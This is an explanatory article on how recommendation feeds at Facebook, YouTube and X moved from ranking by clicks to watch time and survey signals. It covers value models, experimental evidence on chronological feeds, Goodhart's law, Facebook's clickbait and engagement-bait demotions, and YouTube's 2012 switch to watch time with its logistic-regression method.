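# How recommendation feeds moved from ranking by clicks to watch time to survey-based measures of value

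## How a feed is ranked and why it needs a proxy

A recommendation feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform such as YouTube, Facebook, Instagram or X selects and orders for each user. The first social feeds showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Most large platforms now sort by a score based mainly on predictions of whether the user will click, like, comment, share or keep watching. Ideally, they would sort by how much each item is worth to the user, but they can't observe that directly. They therefore rank by measurable proxies, which they have changed more than once. In 2012, YouTube moved from clicks towards watch time, the minutes people spend watching. Both YouTube and Facebook have since added predictions of how users would answer survey questions about specific videos and posts.

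Some kind of sorting is hard to avoid because most people have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session, as Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, points out in its public description of the Facebook feed. Facebook (2021) wrote on its engineering blog that without machine learning, heavily promotional posts could flood a feed, as could acquaintances who post so often that they bury posts from the people a user is closest to.

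### From candidate posts to a score

Meta describes four steps for ranking posts from the friends, Pages and Groups that a user has already chosen. First, the system collects every recent post, or older post with new activity, that the user could see, leaving out anything flagged for breaking Facebook's rules. Second, it looks up thousands of signals about these posts. Some concern the viewer, such as the time of day, the device and past comments on the same Page. Some concern the post, such as whether it links to a site that is far more popular on Facebook than on the rest of the web. Others concern how other people have reacted so far. Third, more than 100 prediction models use the signals to estimate, for example, how likely the user is to comment, how long they will watch and whether they would call the post worth their time. Fourth, the system combines the estimates into one "relevance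 score" per post and sorts by it, with some spacing so that a single Group does not take several places in a row. It adds advertisements and recommended posts from strangers last.

Each prediction model learns from logs of the many posts people have already seen. For comments, the logs record whether each person who saw a post commented on it, and training fits a function from the signals to the probability that someone will comment.

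X works in much the same way. According to the notes to its published code, X draws candidates from the accounts a user follows and from a wider pool of posts across the site, then uses one neural network, based on the Grok language model, to predict the probability of each kind of engagement. Engagement means any recorded action on an item, including time spent watching. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that the version X released on 20 January 2026 ranks by these predictions alone and no longer uses hand-engineered features, the statistics that engineers choose and tune themselves.

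The formula that turns predictions into a score is the value model. In its usual form it is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the user and i is the item. Each p is the predicted probability that the user takes a particular action on the item, or a predicted amount if the action has a length, as watching does. Each w is the weight the platform gives to that action. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 10. A post with a 12% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so it ranks higher. If the platform cuts the weight on comments to 2, the scores become 0.14 and 0.11, and the order reverses even though the predictions are the same.

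In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) summarize a day-long workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. They report that the full formula in a real value model often has hundreds of further terms, or weights that shift with context, and that there is no agreed way to find the weights that would most increase long-term use. Experiments can isolate the effect of a set of weights, but each set needs a large and long trial, so a platform can test only a few. Past data cover far more cases, but heavy and light users differ in ways that analysts cannot fully adjust for.

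### Tests, holdout groups and four senses of "maximize"

Before a platform changes its formula for everyone, it runs an A/B test. Engineers randomly split users into two groups and give the new formula to only one. Because the assignment is random, a difference in averages too large to be luck must come from the change. To measure the combined long-run effect of many changes, the platform uses a holdout group, keeping some users on an older version for months or years while everyone else receives each new feature, and then compares the two groups.

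These methods matter for reading any claim that a platform "maximizes" something. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which that could be true:

- The topline objective is a goal for the whole company or a team, such as daily active users, revenue, or a low share of views going to posts that break the rules.
- The holdback objective is what a team tries to move over six to twelve months, and the team checks it against a holdout group that did not get its new features.
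- The launch objective decides whether a single feature ships. It comes from an A/B test, typically of one or two weeks, and uses quick-moving counts such as clicks and impressions (an impression is one showing of one item to one user).
- The value function objective is whatever the ranking formula adds up, for instance the predicted probability of a click.

A proxy can change at one of these levels without changing at the others. YouTube tells creators that its system has two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. The same help page lists clicks, viewing time, likes and survey responses among the signals the system learns from. The goals and signals are compatible because the goals belong at the top level and the signals much nearer the bottom, but a reader who knows only the stated goals does not know what the formula rewards.

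The levels can also conflict. Suppose engineers add a survey-based term to the formula, but managers still approve launches based on time spent over a two-week test. Any weight on the new term large enough to reduce viewing time will fail the test. The survey term will survive only where it makes little difference or agrees with time spent, so the old proxy will still control the feed through launch decisions.

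### What happens when users get a chronological feed

Platforms rank by predicted engagement because people use the product more when feeds are ranked this way. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched to it in 2016, and Reddit did in 2021. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that serve users' own stated intentions, notes that even Reddit, once known for its fairly simple "Hot" list, adopted this approach.

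The best evidence on the effect of ranking comes from experiments that removed it, which Cunningham and colleagues collect. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed. Their time on the site had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In similar but longer experiments in 2020, time spent fell over three months by about 20% on Facebook and about 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and a 2022 paper reported that their impressions per day were about 38% below normal. Several platforms at the workshop also described long-running experiments in which users spent less time and retention fell, meaning that fewer people came back.

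The two Facebook figures suggest that short tests can be misleading, though the comparison is loose because the experiments differed in year and probably in design. A team with only the first ten days of data would have estimated the loss from chronological order at a small fraction of what the three-month experiment found.

It is harder to say how much of the loss comes from engagement prediction itself, because the comparison group in these experiments had the full production formula, with all its other terms, and the "chronological" feeds usually kept some quality filters and rules for variety. The experiments also measured only viewers. Giving a few users a different feed does not change what anybody posts, so the results leave out any effect that ranking has through creators. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this problem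 with the 2020 study in particular, because ranking could shape users' attitudes indirectly by rewarding some kinds of post over others, and changing individual users' feeds would not capture that.

A newest-first feed is not a clean baseline either. The chronological feeds of 2020 raised the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts per day. The ranked feeds in both cases also contained terms that pushed low-quality posts down, so the difference should not be credited to engagement ranking.

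Evidence from X is more mixed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. The opposite switch lowered it by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The two groups may be different sorts of user, because participants had their own feed settings before the study (76% were on the algorithmic feed, the default). Gauthier and colleagues also found that people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm after it was turned off, which may reduce the effect of leaving it. They detected no effect of either switch on users' wellbeing.

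Two further results support this. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to re-order people's feeds and check every minute which site was active. Together, its re-rankings cut active time on Facebook and Reddit, as one would expect if those companies had tuned their feeds for time, but raised it on X. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used retweet data to simulate a chronological feed, which reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, though engagement rose in about a third of runs. The evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases use is therefore strong for Facebook and Instagram, where the drops were large and came from random assignment. It is weaker for today's X, whose current formula may not be very close to the one that would keep people there longest.

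### Proxies, exploits and Goodhart's law

All of these experiments measure how much people use a feed, which can differ from how much they value it. A person can spend an hour on a feed and wish they had not. Because a platform cannot observe the value it cares about, it ranks by engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that value. Meta acknowledges that no single prediction perfectly gauges whether a post is valuable to someone, and says this is why it combines so many.

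An exploit is content, or a tactic, that scores well on a proxy without giving people the value the proxy stands for. Clickbait is the familiar case, a headline or thumbnail that wins clicks by withholding or misstating what the item contains. Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a feed this can happen with no bad faith at all. Out of thousands of candidates, sorting by a proxy lifts the ones that the proxy overrates most, simply because those have the highest scores. Creators then see what rises and make more of it, which adds to the supply of overrated items. (Formal models of proxy failure make both effects precise.)

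The choice of proxy can change which video a feed ranks first. In this example with invented numbers, four videos are candidates for the top place. The last two columns give shares of the people who clicked.

| Video (invented figures) | Click probability | Minutes per click | Rate it 4 or 5 stars at once | Still glad the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, misleading thumbnail | 0.20 | 0.5 | 10% | 5% |
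| B, padded video | 0.08 | 6 | 35% | 30% |
| C, tutorial | 0.08 | 3.5 | 85% | 80% |
| D, cliffhanger clip | 0.10 | 4.5 | 60% | 20% |

Multiplying click probability by minutes per click gives the expected minutes watched each time the platform shows the video. Multiplying that result by one of the two shares counts only the minutes viewers approve of, either immediately or a day later.

| Video (invented figures) | Clicks | Expected minutes | Minutes × immediate rating | Minutes × next-day judgement |
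|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.168 | 0.144 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.238 | 0.224 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.270 | 0.090 |

Ranking by clicks puts the video with the misleading thumbnail first. Ranking by expected minutes puts it last and the padded video first, because six slow minutes count for more than three and a half useful ones. Ranking by an immediate star rating puts the cliffhanger first instead of the padded video, though most viewers enjoy the cliffhanger while it lasts and few are glad of it the next day. The tutorial comes first only when the ranking uses viewers' next-day judgement.

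Changing the weights would not have put the tutorial first. Suppose a value model adds clicks and minutes, counting each click as w minutes. The padded video ranks first when w is below 1.5, the cliffhanger when w is between 1.5 and 3.5, and the misleading thumbnail when w is above 3.5. The tutorial always ranks below the padded video because it gets the same number of clicks but holds people for less time. To move it up, the platform has to measure something that clicks and minutes do not capture. Even the immediate rating is not enough here, and the next-day judgement is harder to collect because the platform must reach the same viewer a second time.

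## Ranking by clicks and the demotion of clickbait

People decide whether to click on something based only on a headline, a picture and the name of the account that posted it. A click therefore shows that these looked appealing, but not whether the content lived up to them. When a platform ranks by predicted clicks, it rewards accounts for posting the most tempting headlines and pictures, even when those promise more than the content delivers.

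Clickbait that withholds information relies on the "curiosity gap", in which the writer tells readers just enough to make them want an answer and leaves the answer out. Ingram (2016), in *What Does Facebook's Latest Algorithm Change Mean for Publishers?*, lists it among the tricks of the trade.

Suppose 1,000 people see a story in their feeds about an actor tripping on a red carpet (the numbers here are invented). If the headline names the actor and describes the fall, 60 people click and 50 are glad they did. If it only promises that readers will never believe who tripped, 200 people click and the same 50 are glad. The click probability rises from 0.06 to 0.20, so the story's score more than triples, but the number of people who wasted a visit rises from 10 to 150. Many of the 940 people who scrolled past the descriptive headline still learned the news from it, a benefit that click counts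 don't include.

Clickbait also harms people who don't click on it. El-Arini and Tang explained in *News Feed FYI*, Facebook's August 2014 announcement of its first clickbait rule, that posts with many clicks reached more people and appeared higher in the feed, where they could drown out posts from friends.

### YouTube when views drove discovery

In 2012, YouTube told creators that it had until then designed its search and suggestion features to drive views, which favored videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching. It gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example creators would recognize.

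Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, described the effect of ranking by clicks in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). His team had used machine learning to maximize clicks, and views shot up. But someone searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If that person then tried several more videos, each one counted as a success. A disappointing search could therefore score higher than one that led immediately to the right video, which produced only one view.

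YouTube gave video responses a prominent position beside the video they answered. Some uploaders, whom other users called "reply girls", exploited this by posting short, barely relevant replies to popular videos. These replies could reach a large audience if their misleading thumbnails showed a low-cut top.

Some people made a living from misleading videos. Goodrow recalled a call from a creator who had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage after YouTube began ranking by watch time. Laura Lee, a YouTube manager, told an industry panel that the company made the change after looking for systematic ways to stop creators from gaming its search engine, according to Digital Trends' *YouTube's 'Time Watched' signal was implemented because of misleading thumbnail previews*. Facebook instead kept counting clicks and other engagement and tried to detect when they were misleading.

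### Facebook's first detectors in 2014

Facebook started by demoting "like-baiting", in which a Page explicitly asks readers to like, comment on or share a post so that more people will see it. Owens and Turitzin announced the change in April 2014 in *Cleaning Up News Feed Spam*. Users surveyed by Facebook rated such posts 15% less relevant on average than other posts with similar numbers of likes, comments and shares. A formula based on those counts would score both groups about the same, so the gap is a rough measure of how much the requests had inflated the counts.

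The rule initially focused on Pages that often made explicit requests, so occasional requests and broad hints could get through. Owens and Turitzin promised that Pages genuinely trying to start a discussion would not suffer, but the rule could still affect a charity that regularly asked supporters to share its appeals. Facebook did not explicitly exempt such appeals until 2017.

Facebook's August 2014 update addressed headlines. In an initial survey, people preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article. This conflicted with the click data, and Ingram (2016), in *You'll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait*, asked whether Facebook should follow what people do or what they say they want. There is a good argument for following the survey in this case, because clicking on a headline that hides what the article is about is evidence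 only that the reader wanted to find out, not that they would have chosen the article had they known.

El-Arini and Tang described two signals for telling good clicks from bad ones. The first was how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking. If they tended to come straight back, Facebook took this as a sign that they hadn't found what they wanted. The second was the ratio of clicks to discussion. If many people opened a link but few liked or commented on the post afterwards, that also counted against it.

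### The same fix in web search

Search engines had for years used dwell time, the time a person spends on a page after clicking. Clicks on search results were misleading too, because people favor results near the top of the page and results with attractive captions. A common remedy was to count a click as satisfied only if the searcher stayed at least 30 seconds. This threshold came from *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, by Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, which compared people's behavior with satisfaction ratings they gave through a browser plugin as they searched.

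A few months before Facebook's update, Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) showed how crude the 30-second rule was in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*. Human judges reviewed 7,500 queries from the logs of a large commercial search engine and estimated whether each click had satisfied the searcher. The rule gets both of these cases wrong: someone who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parmesan was satisfied after 19 seconds on an easy page, and someone who looked up abdominal aortic aneurysm was dissatisfied after 55 seconds on a difficult one. Kim and colleagues found that the time needed depended on a page's topic, length and reading difficulty, and they predicted satisfaction significantly better by modeling dwell time separately for different kinds of page.

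Base rates are also a problem in their data, since the judges considered 82.8% of the clicks satisfied. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of dissatisfied clicks and 20% of satisfied ones led to short visits. Out of 1,000 clicks, about 103 dissatisfied ones and 166 satisfied ones would lead to short visits, so most short visits would come from people who had found what they wanted.

Facebook could partly avoid this by averaging over everyone who clicked a link, which reduces the effect of people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a phone call. Averaging does not help an article that every reader can finish in ten seconds. Facebook also lacked a check that search engines have, because people scrolling through a feed are not entering queries. Searchers who are unhappy with a result often reword their query, and Kim and colleagues used this to label 104,000 more clicks.

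### Whom the short-visit test hit and missed

Publishers of short news immediately saw that their stories could be mistaken for clickbait. Digiday noted that stories on the business site Quartz typically ran to about 400 words, that USA Today's sports site For the Win aimed for 300 or fewer, and that the satirical paper The Onion often published fewer than 200. A reader could finish one of these stories, be happy with it and return to Facebook within seconds. Matt Galligan of the news service Circa complained that his company's whole aim was to be short and that this did not make its stories clickbait.

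Tony Haile, the chief executive of Chartbeat, which measures reading time for publishers, thought publishers had little to fear from Facebook's test for clickbait. In Chartbeat's *On the Facebook News Feed Algorithm Changes*, he noted that most page views on the internet last less than 15 seconds. Since Facebook was looking for people who came "straight back", he reasoned that its threshold was probably low and that a short piece that matched its headline would probably pass. This is plausible, but Haile was inferring the threshold from Facebook's wording. A lower threshold would protect short news stories, but it would also make it easier for an article with a misleading headline to pass by holding readers for a few more seconds.

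With a low threshold, the test catches a teaser only if the content behind it is too poor to hold people. Someone who follows a teasing headline to a moving three-minute video doesn't come straight back. Critics regularly accused Upworthy of clickbait, yet the site told Digiday that it welcomed the change because its visitors were spending more than 100 million minutes a month on its stories.

Using the ratio of clicks to discussion also led to mistakes. Facebook's *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (2015) reported that people might want to see information about a serious current event without wanting to like or comment on it. A grim and important news report could therefore attract many clicks and few likes, the same pattern Facebook had treated as a sign of clickbait ten months earlier.

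### Reading time in 2015 and 2016

In June 2015, Facebook began using a more direct measure of attention, how long people looked at a post within the feed. It did not simply add up seconds, since one person may spend ten seconds on a post because they enjoy it and another because their connection is slow.

In April 2016 it added a prediction of how long each user would read an article after clicking. Blank and Xu (2016), in *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing*, explained that the ranking would combine the chance of a click with the time spent reading, leave out loading time, and count time only "within a threshold" so that long articles would not gain an unfair advantage. If the threshold works as a cap, the quantity is roughly:

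P(click) × E[min(T, c)]

Here T is the reading time after a click, c is the cap, and E is the average over people who click. With a 60-second cap, a five-minute read and a one-minute read count equally. A 15-second news item still counts for only a quarter as much, so a cap protects medium-length articles but does little for the very short ones that worried Digiday.

Research at Yahoo suggests why a cap was necessary. According to MarTech's *Yahoo Scientists*, people spent longer on longer articles up to about 1,000 words, after which length made little difference. They spent the most time on politics and science and the least on food and entertainment. A cap reduces the advantage of length, but subjects that people spend longer reading about could keep some advantage. Even so, when the Yahoo researchers ranked recommendations by dwell time instead of clicks, both dwell time and the click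 rate rose. The researchers thought this might be because people liked the recommendations better and came back to click on more.

### Why Facebook turned to the wording of headlines

Two years after the first clickbait rule, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that the 2014 test had helped, but that Pages still relied on clickbait and users still complained. Ingram counted the new measure as Facebook's fourth or fifth attempt in two years.

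The earlier tests measured what people did after clicking, but people were complaining that headlines didn't tell them what an article was about before they spent time on it. A long visit doesn't prove that the headline told them. Behavioral tests also can't detect a misleading headline until some people have fallen for it. Many publishers depended on Facebook for readers, so they had strong reasons to keep looking for ways around the tests, and Ingram wrote that they would inevitably try to game whatever rule was in force.

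So Facebook built a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to detect clickbait from the headline itself. Staff labeled tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information needed to understand the article and whether they exaggerated in a way that created misleading expectations. A headline that doesn't name the person who fell on the red carpet withholds information. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates, because the article is about eating too many. The system then learned which phrases are common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as many email spam filters do.

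Facebook did not publish its formula, but a simple spam filter works as follows. Suppose one headline in ten is clickbait, so the odds are 1 to 9. If the phrase "what happens next" appears in 2% of clickbait headlines and 0.02% of others, finding it multiplies the odds by 100. The odds are then 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%. A phrase only twice as common in clickbait would raise the probability from 10% to about 18%, too little to justify a penalty.

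A filter like this can act before anyone clicks, and it doesn't penalize honest news stories for being short. But it uses only the headline, and detecting exaggeration requires comparing the headline with the article. It can also miss a calmly worded lie, which contains no suspicious phrases. Writers can drop a phrase once it starts to lose them readers, and the classifier then has to learn the new one.

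Facebook's system for judging headlines by their wording would wrongly flag some jokes and quotations. Ingram's report on the change and The Christian Science Monitor's *You won't believe what Facebook is doing to clickbait headlines* both had titles in the style Facebook was penalizing. The Monitor also objected that judging words took Facebook further into editorial decisions than its previous method, which had only recorded whether readers left quickly. The objection has some force, because the staff who labeled the headlines had to decide how much information a headline should give.

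The penalty applied to whole Pages and web domains that consistently posted clickbait, and it ended if they stopped. This gave publishers a reason to reform, but it also meant that habitual offenders lost readers even on their honest headlines, and that a generally careful Page could post a misleading headline without being penalized.

The blogger Gruber (2016) expected the change to reduce engagement in the short term but thought it was right in the long run. He compared clickbait to the boy who cried wolf, implying that it makes readers less likely to trust other headlines. Facebook's April 2014 update offers some support for this view. The update also demoted links that tricked people into visiting pages full of ads, for instance by pretending to lead to a photo album. In early testing, clicks on links leading away from Facebook rose by 5%, which Owens and Turitzin took as a sign that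 people found the remaining posts more trustworthy. This is weak evidence about teasing headlines, because the test was short and internal and involved an extreme kind of deception. Facebook's much longer test of switching off clickbait demotion, covered under return visits, bears more directly on Gruber's prediction.

### The refinements of 2017

In May 2017, Babu, Liu and Zhang announced in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* that Facebook would judge individual posts as well as whole Pages, which dealt with much of the unfairness of penalizing whole Pages. Using hundreds of thousands of labeled headlines, they had also found that detection improved when they treated withholding information and exaggeration as separate signals. Separating them makes sense because the wording differs. A headline that withholds information replaces the fact with a phrase like "and saw THIS", while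 an exaggerated one may state the supposed fact in full, such as that ginger tea is the secret to everlasting youth.

A classifier built from phrases also has to be rebuilt for each language, unlike a test based on return times. Facebook was only beginning to test other languages in May 2017. It announced the extension to Hindi in July 2018, nearly two years after the first classifier, and to Indonesian and Bengali that December.

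Facebook's other updates in 2017 addressed more than headlines. In May, it began to reduce the visibility of links to low-quality web pages, Ingram (2017) reported in *Facebook Tweaks News Feed to Crack Down on 'Low Quality' Sites*. In June, it limited the reach of a "tiny group" of people who shared vast amounts of low-quality material every day, according to Fortune (2017). In August, it targeted posts with fake play buttons, according to Huddleston (2017) in *Facebook Declares War on Video Clickbait*. A headline filter would have missed these buttons because they are part of the image.

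Nieman Lab observed that Facebook's motives were partly self-interested, since users who feel duped less often are more likely to stay. That gave Facebook a commercial reason to act on clickbait even if it lost some clicks, but the same reason doesn't apply to an exploit that people never notice.

### Engagement bait

In December 2017 Facebook followed its earlier like-baiting rule with a broader category, "engagement bait". SiliconANGLE's *Facebook demotes spammy posts begging for likes and comments* (2017) lists five types, which ask for votes, reactions, shares, tags or comments. In vote baiting, for instance, a Page turns the reaction buttons into a poll. Share baiting, according to Snopes (2017), offers a contest entry or some other inducement for sharing a post.

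Facebook's method had changed since 2014. Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, said that staff had categorized hundreds of thousands of posts to train a machine-learning model, which would be used to demote individual posts. Pages that offended repeatedly would face a stricter penalty, phased in over several weeks to give them time to adapt. Facebook exempted requests for help, advice or recommendations, such as a missing-child report, a fundraiser or a question about where to travel. These exemptions protect the most obvious innocent cases, but they require the model to distinguish sincere requests from insincere ones that use the same words. They do not protect a small business that runs an ordinary competition and asks its customers to share the post.

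Facebook's rule against these requests covered English at first and 22 more languages by the end of June 2018. Facebook extended it to comments in November 2018 and to the audio of videos in January 2019. Before then, a Page could have avoided the rule by having someone ask for likes aloud in a video. The rule still applies only when there is a request to detect, so it doesn't address posts that get hundreds of comments by making people angry, which is a problem with ranking by comments and reshares.

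### Whether clickbait declined

No independent group appears to have measured how much clickbait people saw on Facebook before and after these changes. Peysakhovich and Hendrix said that the 2014 update had helped, but gave no figure. The long run of updates shows that the problem persisted, but not whether it was growing or shrinking, because a company might keep adjusting even a detector that worked well.

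Publishers' traffic is not a good measure of the effect of demoting clickbait. Ingram reported in April 2016 that some outlets' Facebook traffic had fallen by as much as 40% over about six months, and in August he reported losses of up to 30% for some mainstream sites. He linked the August figure to changes that favored users' posts about their own lives over links to news. Those changes could reduce traffic to honest and misleading publishers alike.

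To measure the change properly, researchers would need a random sample of the posts people saw, with human ratings of how well each headline matched its article. They would also need a control group whose feed had no clickbait demotion, since headline styles also change for other reasons. Outsiders can collect headlines from public Pages, but only Facebook could run that comparison at full scale.

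### Current rules at Meta and YouTube

Little is public about how Meta's clickbait detectors work in 2026. The company still lists a ranking signal that compares a linked site's popularity on Facebook with its popularity on the rest of the web. This signal would identify publishers that depend mainly on feed traffic, whatever phrases they use.

YouTube has moved from demoting the worst clickbait to removing it. In December 2024, YouTube (2024) announced stronger enforcement against "egregious clickbait", meaning videos whose title or thumbnail advertises something the video does not contain, especially about breaking news or current events. One of its examples is a title announcing the president's resignation on a video that never discusses one. YouTube planned to begin in India over the following months, to remove offending videos at first without issuing strikes (formal penalties that can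 lead to a creator losing their channel), and to concentrate on new uploads. It is unclear how far enforcement has since spread beyond India or how many videos YouTube has removed.

This rule covers false but calmly worded titles that a phrase filter would miss, because a reviewer or a model has to compare the title with the video. It doesn't cover most titles that withhold information. A creator can leave the answer out of the title and reveal it in the final minute, and the video will still contain what the title promised.

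YouTube still needed such a rule more than twelve years after it stopped ranking by views, because a misleading title can also help a video that is ranked by watch time. If a false title triples the clicks but halves the time each visitor stays, the video's expected watch time rises by 50%.

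## Ranking by watch time

People give up more time to watch a video than to click on one. Someone who opens a video with a misleading thumbnail can leave within seconds, so the video gets much less credit when it is measured by watch time than by views. In an interview with Tandon for the magazine Businessworld, Goodrow reasoned that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, that is a sign that YouTube is giving them more value. Watch time is a good measure of value when people choose deliberately between videos of similar length. It is less reliable when a video keeps playing because nobody stopped it, or takes eight minutes to give a two-minute answer.

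### The switch in 2012

Goodrow needed about six months to win the argument inside the company, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a commentary that draws on the investor John Doerr's account. In March 2012, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced that time watched would matter most in choosing the videos beside the player and on the homepage, though YouTube would still consider clicks. The change took effect on 15 March. The announcement compared choosing videos by clicks to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing.

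In August, YouTube explained that it was trying to lengthen the whole viewing session, so it favored suggestions that increased the time a person would spend on the next video and the ones after it. Suppose people watch one video for six minutes and then leave the site, but watch another for four minutes and then spend ten more minutes on other videos. YouTube would prefer to suggest the second video because it leads to 14 minutes of viewing in total, even though people watch the first one for longer.

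YouTube extended watch-time ranking to search in October 2012, as described in *YouTubes' search is now ranking videos by 'minutes watched'* (2012), a mid-October post by the marketing agency DAC Group. YouTube described the results of its search experiments as "less clicking, more watching". That is good for someone looking for a boxing match, but less clearly good for someone who wants to know how to reset a router and would prefer a 40-second answer.

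### What happened to views and viewing time

Views fell by about 20% in a single day, according to Goodrow, who told Business Insider this in 2015 and repeated it on YouTube's blog in 2021. Because the fall was so sudden, the new ranking almost certainly caused it. YouTube should have expected views to fall if the change worked, since failed searches had been inflating the count.

The effect on viewing time is harder to establish. Goodrow told Business Insider that as many people visited the site as before and that watch time rose significantly. He told Tandon that the increase was YouTube's second largest ever, after the one that followed its move to Google's search system. Neither article gives a figure for the increase.

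Softpedia (2012) reported on 15 May that people were watching an average of 3.95 minutes per video, up from 3.39 in January and 2.96 in March 2011. It did not say where the figures came from. Business Insider later repeated a claim that the average had risen from one minute to four within a year, which is probably a garbled version of the same one-minute rise.

Audience figures from the measurement company Comscore provide a rough check. They cover US viewing on all of Google's sites, but Comscore (2012) noted that YouTube accounted for most of it. For January, Streaming Media's *January Video Rankings* gives the viewers and minutes, and International Business Times gives the number of videos. The April and May figures come from Comscore's monthly releases. The last column is viewers multiplied by minutes per viewer, divided by videos.

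| Month in 2012 | Viewers (millions) | Minutes per viewer | Videos watched (billions) | Total minutes (billions) | Minutes per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 152.0 | 449 | 18.6 | 68.2 | 3.7 |
| April | 157.7 | 432 | 17.0 | 68.1 | 4.0 |
| May | 151.7 | 462 | 17.6 | 70.1 | 4.0 |

The spring figure of 3.95 minutes is supported, but the January figure of 3.39 looks too low, at least for the United States. A starting point of 3.7 makes the rise since January only about half as large as Softpedia reported. Total minutes watched in the US rose by about 3% between January and May, which are equally long months, even though the number of videos watched fell by about 5%. Softpedia said that total time on the site had fallen, apparently because it assumed that fewer views meant less viewing.

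The rise did not continue steadily. VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* followed the same Comscore series for longer and found that time per viewer rose from 418 minutes in February 2012 to a peak of 525 in July, then fell to 419 in September. The September figure was 10.9% higher than a year earlier, while time per viewer across all the video sites that Comscore tracked rose by 19.8% over the same period.

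Online videos were also getting longer before YouTube changed its ranking. The average length reached 6 minutes 24 seconds in March 2012, 1 minute 12 seconds more than a year earlier, according to Tubefilter's *The Average Online Video is 6.4 Minutes Long (and Getting Longer)* (2012). So some of the increase in minutes per video would probably have happened under the old ranking. YouTube's experiments could separate the effect of the new ranking from that of longer videos, but YouTube has published only the direction of the results.

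### The billion-hour goal

YouTube was open about wanting people to watch more. In its August 2012 explanation, it said that people watched over 4 billion hours a month on the site, but that the average household also spent several hours a day watching television. YouTube still had to grow a lot to become "the most important media in more people's lives". It presented this goal as compatible with serving viewers well, because people who watch more are presumably happier with what they find. Longer views would also bring in more revenue by giving YouTube more chances to insert advertisements.

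That autumn, YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at the time, Efrati reported in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. The target equaled about 20% of the time people spent watching television. Four billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day, is a slightly higher starting point than Efrati's, but even from there YouTube needed to grow by roughly 60% a year. By 2014, it was a third of the way to the target, according to MediaPost. YouTube (2017) announced that it had reached the target in 2016.

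Watch time was YouTube's main company-wide target as well as part of the ranking formula. YouTube used its company-wide metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff, according to *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019). An engineer whose feature left people more satisfied after less viewing would therefore have had to argue against that target.

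### How a model predicts minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) gives the fullest public account of YouTube's ranking formula. One neural network picked out a few hundred candidate videos and a second scored them. The score was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression, where an impression without a click counted as zero. YouTube kept adjusting the function in response to A/B tests.

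To predict this, Covington and colleagues adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. It turns the signals about a viewer and a video into a number z and treats e^z as the odds of a click. The odds are the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25.

In ordinary training, every impression counts equally. Covington and colleagues instead gave each clicked impression a weight equal to the time the person watched, and each unclicked impression a weight of 1. One click followed by ten minutes of viewing then counted as much as ten clicks each followed by one minute.

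To see what the model learns, take N impressions that look identical to it, of which people clicked k. Let Tᵢ be the minutes watched after click i. The model has to give all of these impressions the same probability q, and training picks the q that minimizes the weighted loss:

L(q) = −(ΣTᵢ) · log q − (N − k) · log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the learned odds:

q / (1 − q) = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

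Now write P for the click rate k/N and E[T] for the expected watch time per impression, ΣTᵢ/N. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by N gives:

odds = E[T] / (1 − P) ≈ E[T] · (1 + P)

When clicks are rare, P is close to zero and the odds nearly equal the expected watch time, so YouTube can use e^z directly to predict minutes watched.

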